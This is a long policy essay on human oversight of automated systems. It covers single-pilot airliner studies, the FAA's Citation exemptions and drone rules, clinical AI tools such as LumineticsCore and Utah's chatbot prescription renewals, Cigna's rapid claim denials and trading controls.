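Pilots can report their own errors with some protection. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Analysts therefore hear about near misses as well as crashes. Regulators also certify the cockpit's displays and alarms together with the aircraft, and must be satisfied that the crew can use them.

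These safeguards do not prevent the decline in attention that psychologists have measured since Mackworth, and Air France 447 crashed with most of them in place. But they give pilots several chances to avoid or correct a mistake. George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, had an owner's manual and a series of warnings that he could clear by shifting into park.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

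Aircraft manufacturers would like to loosen the two-pilot rule. Under the more modest of two ideas, extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. The more ambitious idea is single-pilot operation of a large airliner for the whole flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both from the Dutch and German aerospace research centers, NLR and DLR, which reported in June 2025. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry and surveyed pilots. They also ran two sets of experiments in realistic simulators, one in an Airbus A320 simulator on fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and one in an A350 simulator on normal flight and failures. For each event that can happen on a flight, from a fuel leak to a hijacking,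 they then asked whether a pilot alone would be as safe as two.

Solo periods in the simulators lasted up to 150 minutes. European guidance already allows one pilot to take a "controlled rest" in the seat, but for no more than 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly.

The worst hazard is that the pilot who is awake becomes unable to fly. *D-8 Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data for the 1980s in which pilots on scheduled airline flights were incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The difference is large, although these aircraft were smaller and had less automation than a modern airliner.

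Partial incapacitation is harder to detect and apparently much more common. More than 4,000 pilots answered the survey's questions on the subject, and on average they reported noticing a colleague's subtle incapacitation about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. If that rate held for pilots flying alone, a flight with five solo hours would have about a 1 percent chance of such an episode. The rate is uncertain because the survey didn't define the term, and the impairment pilots mentioned most often was fatigue. Pilots may also have remembered the bad flights best, but they could count only the cases they had noticed.

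In a 1971 experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a simulated subtle incapacitation in a fellow pilot. The researchers found no device that could match a colleague. A camera can measure how long a person's eyes stay closed, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat it. A system that monitors for odd control inputs won't detect much in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods. A flight attendant could check every 15 minutes, but would discover an unconscious pilot late and might miss a confused one entirely. Many cargo flights also carry no cabin crew.

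Flying alone also seems to worsen fatigue, although the researchers found little direct evidence from real flights. In the A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot can't help immediately. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia may last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person stays usefully conscious for 15 to 30 seconds, so the resting pilot would have about that long to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. But the A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire. It had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, though for less than three minutes.

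Crews in the simulators found it hard to keep a pilot who had just woken out of decisions for a fixed recovery time, and thought it particularly unrealistic when that pilot was the pilot in command. The law gives final authority to the captain, even one who woke a minute ago, but a safe procedure would forbid the captain to use it until the recovery time had passed. Regulators would have to say whether command passes to the pilot who was already awake, for how long, and what happens if the captain disagrees. The captain of Air France 447 faced a similar problem when he returned from his rest about three minutes before the crash.

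Nobody else checks the work of a pilot who is alone, and a pilot who checks their own choice may repeat the misunderstanding that led to it. In one A350 scenario, a solo pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for the diversion. The two pilots found the mistake when the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, such as whether an entered value is within range, but the researchers found nothing that could check every decision.

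The solo pilot also has to stay strapped in for the whole solo period in case of turbulence. That period is longer than the average time healthy pilots go between visits to the toilet, which is a little more than two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that the arrangement would be as safe as two pilots. Their main concerns were incapacitation, sleep inertia and cross-checking.

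The same problems are harder to solve when there is only one pilot on the aircraft. If that pilot collapses during takeoff, the aircraft has to react almost at once, then choose an airport, fly there and land. As Rutten and colleagues point out, an airliner able to do all this could fly itself. Its pilot would mostly monitor a machine that hardly needed help and would occasionally have to make a difficult decision without warning, which is a job people do badly.

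A pilot on the ground could back up the one in the air, but the link between them would have to be secure and reliable. A ground pilot who looked after several flights would be bored for hours and then suddenly very busy. If each flight had its own ground pilot, the airline would still be employing two pilots per flight, and they would find it harder to talk to each other.

### Manufacturers and unions

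Manufacturers have a reasonable case. One pilot already flies alone whenever the other takes a controlled rest or goes to the toilet, and a planned solo period in an aircraft designed for it might be safer. Airliners today can descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure, and some can follow a collision warning without the pilot. The solo pilots in the A320 experiment described their workload as comfortable or lower. Each pilot would also have more opportunity to sleep in a proper bed while the other flies, which might leave both more alert for the landing, when alertness matters most.

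The study can't dismiss that case, because manufacturers hadn't told the researchers how their new cockpits would detect an incapacitated pilot or help a pilot who has just woken catch up. The researchers repeatedly wrote that they couldn't judge systems they hadn't seen. They concluded that nobody has shown the idea to be safe enough, not that it is dangerous. Since the manufacturers are asking for the change and have the missing information, it is fair to require them to prove that it is safe enough.

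The proposal also aims to save money by reducing the number of extra pilots that long flights now carry so that everyone can rest. But Rutten and colleagues expected no such saving, because they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay as they are. Without it, airlines would have little reason to pay for new equipment and training, so they would presumably press for longer hours.

Pilot unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America and the European Cockpit Association, campaign against both ideas. Their members know the job, but their jobs also depend on the rule, so the unions would have a reason to defend it even if the second pilot were no use. Their safety argument may still be right, and it is strong on incapacitation, but that interest is a reason to rely on simulator results and accident data where they exist. The survey is weaker evidence because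 the pilots who answered it also had a stake in the result.

A second pilot isn't a complete safeguard either. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A plan that regularly leaves one person alone at the controls would also have to address that risk.

### The Citations that lost their exemption

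The FAA faced a smaller version of the question in September 2026, when it stopped letting one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. Some Citations are certified under the rules for small airplanes, and one pilot may fly them if they have the right equipment. Similar-looking models are certified under the rules for transport aircraft and need two pilots. Since 1984, the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly these transport-certified models after special training.

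The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three main reasons for ending the exemptions. The first is widespread cheating and carelessness. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemption didn't allow, and examiners who had falsified records. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended.

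The FAA also looked at 18 years of accidents and found that the exempted models, flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one pilot. It mentioned a crash in May 2025 that killed six people on board and injured eight on the ground. An examiner had given the pilot an improper check six months earlier, but investigators hadn't yet determined what caused the crash.

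The third reason is that the FAA had granted the exemptions to training companies, not to the pilots who needed them. Once a pilot had finished the course, the company had nothing more to do with the pilot's flights. If the company lost its exemption, the pilot probably wouldn't hear about it and might go on flying illegally.

Administrator Bryan Bedford later told an industry convention in October that the exempted flights had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). But the notice compares one group of single-pilot flights with another, so it can't show how much a second pilot helps. The exempted jets might have more accidents because they are older or heavier, their pilots were badly trained, or they fly more. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown,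 as Ryan (2026) notes in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*. A jet that flies twice as many hours would be expected to have about twice as many accidents.

The evidence of falsified checks is much firmer and is enough to justify the decision. The exemption depended on a promise that special training would make up for the missing second pilot, and the FAA found that many pilots hadn't received that training.

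Industry groups say the FAA punished compliant operators along with the others. They asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group, as described in *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026). In October they proposed an alternative combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval of a modification to an aircraft's design. Bedford was open to it, but the FAA hadn't changed its policy or set a timetable. The certificate would tie the permission to equipment that an inspector can find in the cockpit. This would be harder to fake than a logbook entry, but the FAA would still have to check the training.

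### One supervisor for a whole fleet

American drone rules now mostly follow the cockpit model. Under the rules for small commercial drones, a licensed remote pilot in command has final authority over the flight and must normally keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to deliver parcels across a city needs special permission, and paying a pilot to watch each drone would make the business hard to run.

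In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). They would cover low-altitude drone flights beyond anyone's sight for deliveries, farming, surveying and similar work. The FAA expects software to do nearly all the flying. According to DroneXL (2025), its proposal therefore wouldn't require pilot certificates, which the agency considered inconsistent with this kind of operation.

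The operator, usually a company, would be mainly responsible for complying with the rules. It would have to appoint an operations supervisor, who would answer for overall safety and adequate staff training, as Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) explains. If an operation needed people to follow flights, the operator would use flight coordinators, who would give the automated system high-level commands but wouldn't steer the drones themselves.

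According to Pilot Institute, a training company, the FAA describes the supervisor as "directly responsible" for keeping every drone the company flies safe and secure, and as "the final authority" on the matter. The FAA took this wording almost unchanged from section 91.3, but the supervisor's job is very different from that of a pilot in command.

| | Pilot in command of an airliner | Operations supervisor under the proposal |
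|---|---|---|
| Covers | One aircraft | Every drone the company operates |
| Where the person is | On board | On the ground, and not necessarily following any flight |
| What the person can do | Fly by hand, divert, break a rule in an emergency | Set procedures, train staff, keep drones on the ground |
| Time to act | Seconds to hours | Mostly before the flight |

If a company has 100 drones in the air and one of them heads for a power line, its supervisor will probably learn about it afterward. "Final authority" here means the power to decide how the company flies, or whether it flies at all. That power is useful because a supervisor who sees three similar near misses in a week can ground the fleet, which no airline captain could do. But a court or a newspaper might read "directly responsible" as it applies to a pilot and blame the supervisor for a software fault. The company's own duties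 reduce this risk because they give the FAA somebody else to pursue, much as Britain's licensed operators do for driverless cars. They also avoid the mistake in the Citation exemptions, since the permission holder would run the flights.

Many people in the industry want to keep the pilot. According to DLA Piper (2025), commenters told the FAA that coordinators with simplified controls couldn't step in when automation failed. They also said the rules would ground operators whose skilled pilots fly drones directly. The drone company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot role and finds the title "flight coordinator" too vague for a job that affects safety.

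Somebody should be able to intervene, but a remote pilot could do less for a fleet than the objection implies. One person watching dozens of drones for a rare fault has the vigilance problem Mackworth described, many times over. A drone with no people on board can also land at once or deliberately crash in an empty field, which an airliner can't do. So the automatic response Bainbridge called for is easier to build for a drone, provided that the drone recognizes the fault and can find an empty field.

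In some circumstances, the proposal would require an aircraft with a pilot on board to give way to a drone if the aircraft doesn't broadcast its position. The pilot in command would keep final authority over the aircraft but would have to avoid a small drone that might be almost impossible to see. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on that part of the proposal.

According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the White House office that reviews regulations had been considering the final rule since July 10 and was still doing so on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline.

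## The clinician's signature in diagnosis, prescribing and insurance denials

A clinician who approves a machine's work usually has more time than a driver or a pilot who supervises one. A prescription can wait an hour for a signature and a mammogram can wait a day, so human review should work better in medicine than in most other settings. American law relies heavily on that review. Device law exempts some software whose reasoning a clinician can check, state law reserves prescribing for licensed people, and malpractice law generally places liability on the clinician who acted.

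### Software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require manufacturers to get its permission before they sell a medical device in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of the legal definition of a device, so developers can sell that software to hospitals without the FDA's permission.

Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not be intended to analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the other three. The software must display, analyze or print medical information. It must support health care professionals in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or give them recommendations for doing so. And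 it must let them "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

A program that recommends a blood thinner to a doctor could qualify for the exemption if it shows the guideline and test results behind its advice. The exemption excludes programs that look for tumors on mammograms, however well their findings are explained. It also excludes chatbots that advise patients directly, because it covers only advice to professionals.

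The independent-review condition concerns the software's purpose, not what clinicians do with it. If doctors can open the software's explanation but never do, the software is still exempt. Its developer doesn't have to show the FDA how often doctors disagree with it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026, to replace one dated January 6, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. In 2022 the agency generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Now it won't enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single, clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. This spares doctors from reading bad options that a developer added only to make a list. But with no other options to compare,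 doctors can more easily accept the recommendation without reviewing it.

The FDA also removed most of the language that automatically disqualified software for urgent decisions, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The agency will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can really review the advice. This fits the evidence on supervision better than most rules in other fields do, since a doctor with 20 seconds to act can't trace a recommendation back to its sources.

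### Whom a patient can sue

A patient who sues for malpractice generally must show that a clinician fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation, and that this caused the harm. The lawsuit therefore starts with whoever made the diagnosis or signed the prescription. The patient can also sue the software's developer over a defective product, but the developer can reply that a trained professional made the decision.

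Clinicians can be blamed for overruling software as well as for following it. In a 2025 experiment in the journal *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73 percent when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A short written case is a poor substitute for a trial, but a radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to defer to the AI when in doubt.

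### Eye screening with nobody reading the image

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes. Within minutes, and without a clinician reading the images, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

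The software analyzes images, so it could not have qualified for the Cures Act exemption, and its developer had to test it before selling it. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading center. Among the 819 people whose results they could analyze, the software detected 87 percent of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it.

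The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance for the system. A primary care doctor who has never learned to read retinal images could easily become a moral crumple zone, but the insurance largely prevents that. The doctor still has to make sure that a patient with a positive result gets to a specialist.

The AI exam will wrongly clear about one in eight patients with diabetic eye disease, and nobody may look at their eyes again for a year. A human reader might catch some of these cases but would also bring back the delays and extra appointments that lead many people to skip the exam. In a 2024 trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI exam during a regular clinic visit completed it, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist.

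The FDA has reviewed LumineticsCore, which is used without a clinician reading the images. It does not review exempt decision-support software, which a clinician uses. That exemption makes sense only if clinicians catch enough of the software's errors to make up for the missing review. Most experiments on whether they do have used images or sounds, and the exemption excludes software that analyzes these, so the experiments are better tests of the people than of the exempt software.

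### Wrong advice on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists each graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

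| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tracked only their usual accuracy could not have told which radiologists would catch a mistake. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was misleading.

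The study did not use a real AI product, and a hospital would soon stop using one that gave wrong advice on almost a third of its cases. A better product would mislead radiologists less often, though they might also catch a smaller share of its errors.

### Heart sounds from a failing machine

A hospital's AI system might also work well for months and then break. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians would notice. The study had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing.

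The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, which were correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. With each of the last ten sounds, they also showed a visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen and commit to an answer first, and could change it after seeing the AI's. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is supposed to keep people thinking for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for people who supervise AI agents.

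Participants' final answers were 81 percent correct in the first block, which was worse than the AI alone, and 58 percent correct in the last. Random guessing would have been about 50 percent correct. A participant who realized that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100 percent by giving the opposite answer. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

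In the last block, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The gap may be partly chance, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, but the trial doesn't support the idea that forming a view first protects people from a failing AI.

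Participants' first answers didn't get significantly worse as the AI failed. They could still hear what was wrong with a heart but abandoned their answer when the AI's differed. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

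A clinician's first answer, given before seeing the AI's, may therefore be more useful to the hospital than to the clinician. If the hospital recorded these answers, a sudden rise in disagreement with the AI would point to a fault even if no clinician had noticed one. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, may be better able to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating one patient under time pressure.

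The AI in this experiment failed unusually fast, and participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. The mismatched displays may also have confused people instead of warning them. In a real clinic, a doctor would know more about the patient but would also be tired and busy. A real fault might also be much subtler.

### Colonoscopy and lost skill

Bainbridge's worry about fading skills now has some support from medicine. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to flag possible polyps during colonoscopies. The centers used the AI for only some procedures, so the researchers could compare how well doctors did without it before and after the centers introduced it.

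The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they already knew how to do the job alone.

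A fall of six percentage points within months is surprisingly fast. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no such loss after ten-minute spells of automation. The colonoscopy study was observational, so something else may explain the fall, such as a change in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. To be sure that the AI caused it, researchers would need to follow more doctors for longer and compare them with colleagues who never used the AI. If the AI was the cause, a hospital can't assume that when the AI is switched off, its doctors will perform as well as they did before they started using it.

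### Screening that worked better with AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women for breast cancer. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read the riskiest, on which the software had also marked suspicious spots.

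Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, so the researchers also counted the cancers that turned up between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in 2026. The difference is small, and the researchers concluded only that AI screening was no worse on this measure.

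The radiologists in MASAI still made the final decision, but the hospital assigned two of them to each of the riskiest mammograms and one to each of the others. The trial's results don't conflict with those of Dratsch and colleagues, who showed every radiologist a suggestion for every mammogram and deliberately made some suggestions wrong. A good system can improve results overall even if the radiologists who use it would struggle to catch its mistakes. But MASAI had no group with AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologist who read a low-risk mammogram added anything.

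Clinicians can also ignore good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a small study of a narrowed heart valve, included five cardiologists, one of whom was bad at detecting the condition alone and no better with AI. The other four detected about 78 percent of severe cases alone and 83 percent with AI. The researchers calculated that improvement only after excluding the cardiologist who hadn't benefited, so it is weak evidence that AI helps cardiologists in general. But that cardiologist's results show that keeping a person in charge can also deprive patients of the benefit of a better machine.

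### Utah's prescription renewals

Most state laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription (Quarles, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*). Utah has waived that requirement for a few companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular state rules for a limited trial if the agency that enforces them agrees. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions through a chatbot. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah was the first state to let a chatbot do this without a doctor. Federal law doesn't technically allow it, but the FDA has signaled that it won't intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

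A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine is still working. Doctronic also checks a prescription database. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but it can renew nearly 200 medicines for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

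The state planned to reduce physician review in three stages. It later approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose AI may write first prescriptions for mild acne.

| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each one before a pharmacy receives it | Two physicians approve each one before a pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | A physician reviews each one soon after the AI issues it | Physicians review them every week |
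| 3 | Physicians review a random sample | Physicians review at least 10 percent every month, plus any case with reported harm or disagreement |

Utah's medical licensing board learned about Doctronic's agreement only after the chatbot had gone live. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical judgment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts badly with the old one. Without that judgment, the board warned, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

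The next day, state officials refused to stop the trial. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board only advises the department. The physician's approval was a good reason not to stop the trial that week, but it didn't answer the board's objection to the later stages.

Doctronic has a better answer in the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A chatbot that asks about side effects every time could be more careful than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". A fair test would compare the chatbot's renewals with those doctors actually give, which the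 trial hasn't yet done.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them later.

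### How much agreement proves

Utah relies heavily on how often physicians agree with the AI. In a presentation to the board, the state reported that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. These results are encouraging, but if reviewers see the AI's recommendation before they decide, some of the agreement may be deference, as it was among Dratsch's radiologists. Having reviewers judge some cases without seeing the AI's answer would measure agreement more reliably, although forming a view first didn't keep the clinicians who classified heart sounds from being swayed by the AI.

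Doctronic could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions to move up, and the office must still approve the move. Separate counts are better because a good record with blood pressure pills is poor evidence about asthma drugs. But 250 is a small sample for detecting rare harm. Even if physicians found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

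Nolla must reach at least 95 percent agreement over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that automatically blocks a prescription, for example when the patient is pregnant. The second requirement is more reassuring, because 95 percent agreement allows one disagreement in 20 cases, and some disagreements are more dangerous than others.

The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that review under such plans becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A physician who samples one renewal in ten will never see most of the harmful ones, and may see the rest only after the patient has taken the drug. Sampling can still reveal a pattern, such as the system repeatedly missing a certain drug interaction, and the state can then pause the program. This makes the physician more like an auditor than a prescriber. That is a reasonable job for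 a person, but it protects future patients better than it protects the patient whose prescription is wrong.

### A name on the prescription

Every prescription renewal is issued under a physician's name and license, even when no physician has reviewed it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that this keeps a practitioner accountable for every order.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the state won't discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers. In the third stage, most of these named prescribers would oversee the AI in name only. Protecting them from discipline is fair, since they would have had no chance to prevent a mistake. But the office also tells the public that the licensing standards for physicians in its trials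 are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that protection.

Patients keep their malpractice rights under the waiver, and the companies have to insure themselves against harm caused by the AI or set aside their own money to cover it. An injured patient should therefore be able to sue somebody who can pay, as with LumineticsCore. But Digital Diagnostics doesn't need to put a doctor's name on LumineticsCore's results. In Utah, the doctor's name mainly lets the renewal pass through a system in which pharmacists expect a licensed prescriber, and a patient might reasonably take it as a sign that a doctor had checked the prescription.

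Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the trial can continue past that date only if the office makes a new decision. Utah has meanwhile expanded the program. Legion Health may renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, and August AI also handles renewals. In October the state approved three more trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At that price, paying two physicians to approve every prescription would quickly become expensive, so the company has a strong incentive to reach the later stages.

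### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Health insurers also need clinicians' signatures, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported how the American insurer Cigna met that requirement. Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which the company would pay for it. If they didn't match, the system passed the claim to one of Cigna's doctors to deny.

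According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors didn't open patients' files and could sign off on 50 denials in about ten seconds.

Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. The denials might still have been correct if the matching rules were good, but then the rules determined the outcome and the doctors contributed only their authority to sign. One of the patients ProPublica interviewed, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary.

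Cigna replied that ProPublica had misrepresented the process. The company described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, that speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and procedures. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so the system never denies anyone care. Denying payment after treatment is importantly different from refusing to approve surgery in advance, though the patient may still have to pay the bill. The technology's simplicity is a weak defense, because a reviewer who doesn't look at the case can't catch a simple rule's mistakes either.

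Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case but let others go ahead. He found it plausible that Cigna had broken the terms of its own health plans, which said a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. He did not rule on whether Cigna had done what the patients alleged.

In a separate lawsuit, patients claim that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short older people's nursing care, and that the algorithm had a 90 percent error rate. They base that figure on how often denials were reversed on appeal. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average, so the figure doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong overall. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The lawsuit involves a different tool and a different kind of decision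 from the Cigna case, so it isn't evidence of how accurate Cigna's denials were.

### California's SB 1120

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It prohibits an AI system or other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also let state regulators inspect the software.

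California already required a licensed professional to make these denials. The new law usefully adds a list of what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who never opened the file can't have considered the patient's history, and a regulator can check the insurer's computer logs to see whether the doctor opened it. The law sets no minimum time for a review, but an average of 1.2 seconds would be strong evidence of a violation.

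It could also make mass denials expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. An insurer might find it easier to pay for a cheap blood test than to review the claim. This friction works even if the doctors are no better than the software at judging claims, provided that the insurer had been denying too many. But some claims that deserved refusal would also be paid, and everyone who pays premiums would share that cost.

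The law restricts denials but lets software approve care by itself, which makes sense if wrongful denials do more harm than wrongful approvals. A tired reviewer may still accept whatever denial the software drafts, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment accepted wrong grades, and reading the file first may not prevent this. California's rules also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large companies do, or to the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

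## Supervising trading algorithms through limits and shutdown controls

A trading algorithm can send more than 1,000 orders to a stock exchange in 1.2 seconds, the average time Cigna's doctors spent on a denial. An insurer could hire more doctors and give them longer with each claim, but a trading firm can't have people approve each order without losing the speed it automated to gain. Financial regulators therefore require people to approve the software, test it and set limits on what it may do, and require the firm's computers to enforce those limits.

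In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that places the same order, 300 shares at $20 each, 1,000 times a second. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A supervisor who stopped it after ten seconds would still be too late to prevent the first $60 million in orders.

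### Where the rules put people

The SEC introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers such as hedge funds send orders under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them.

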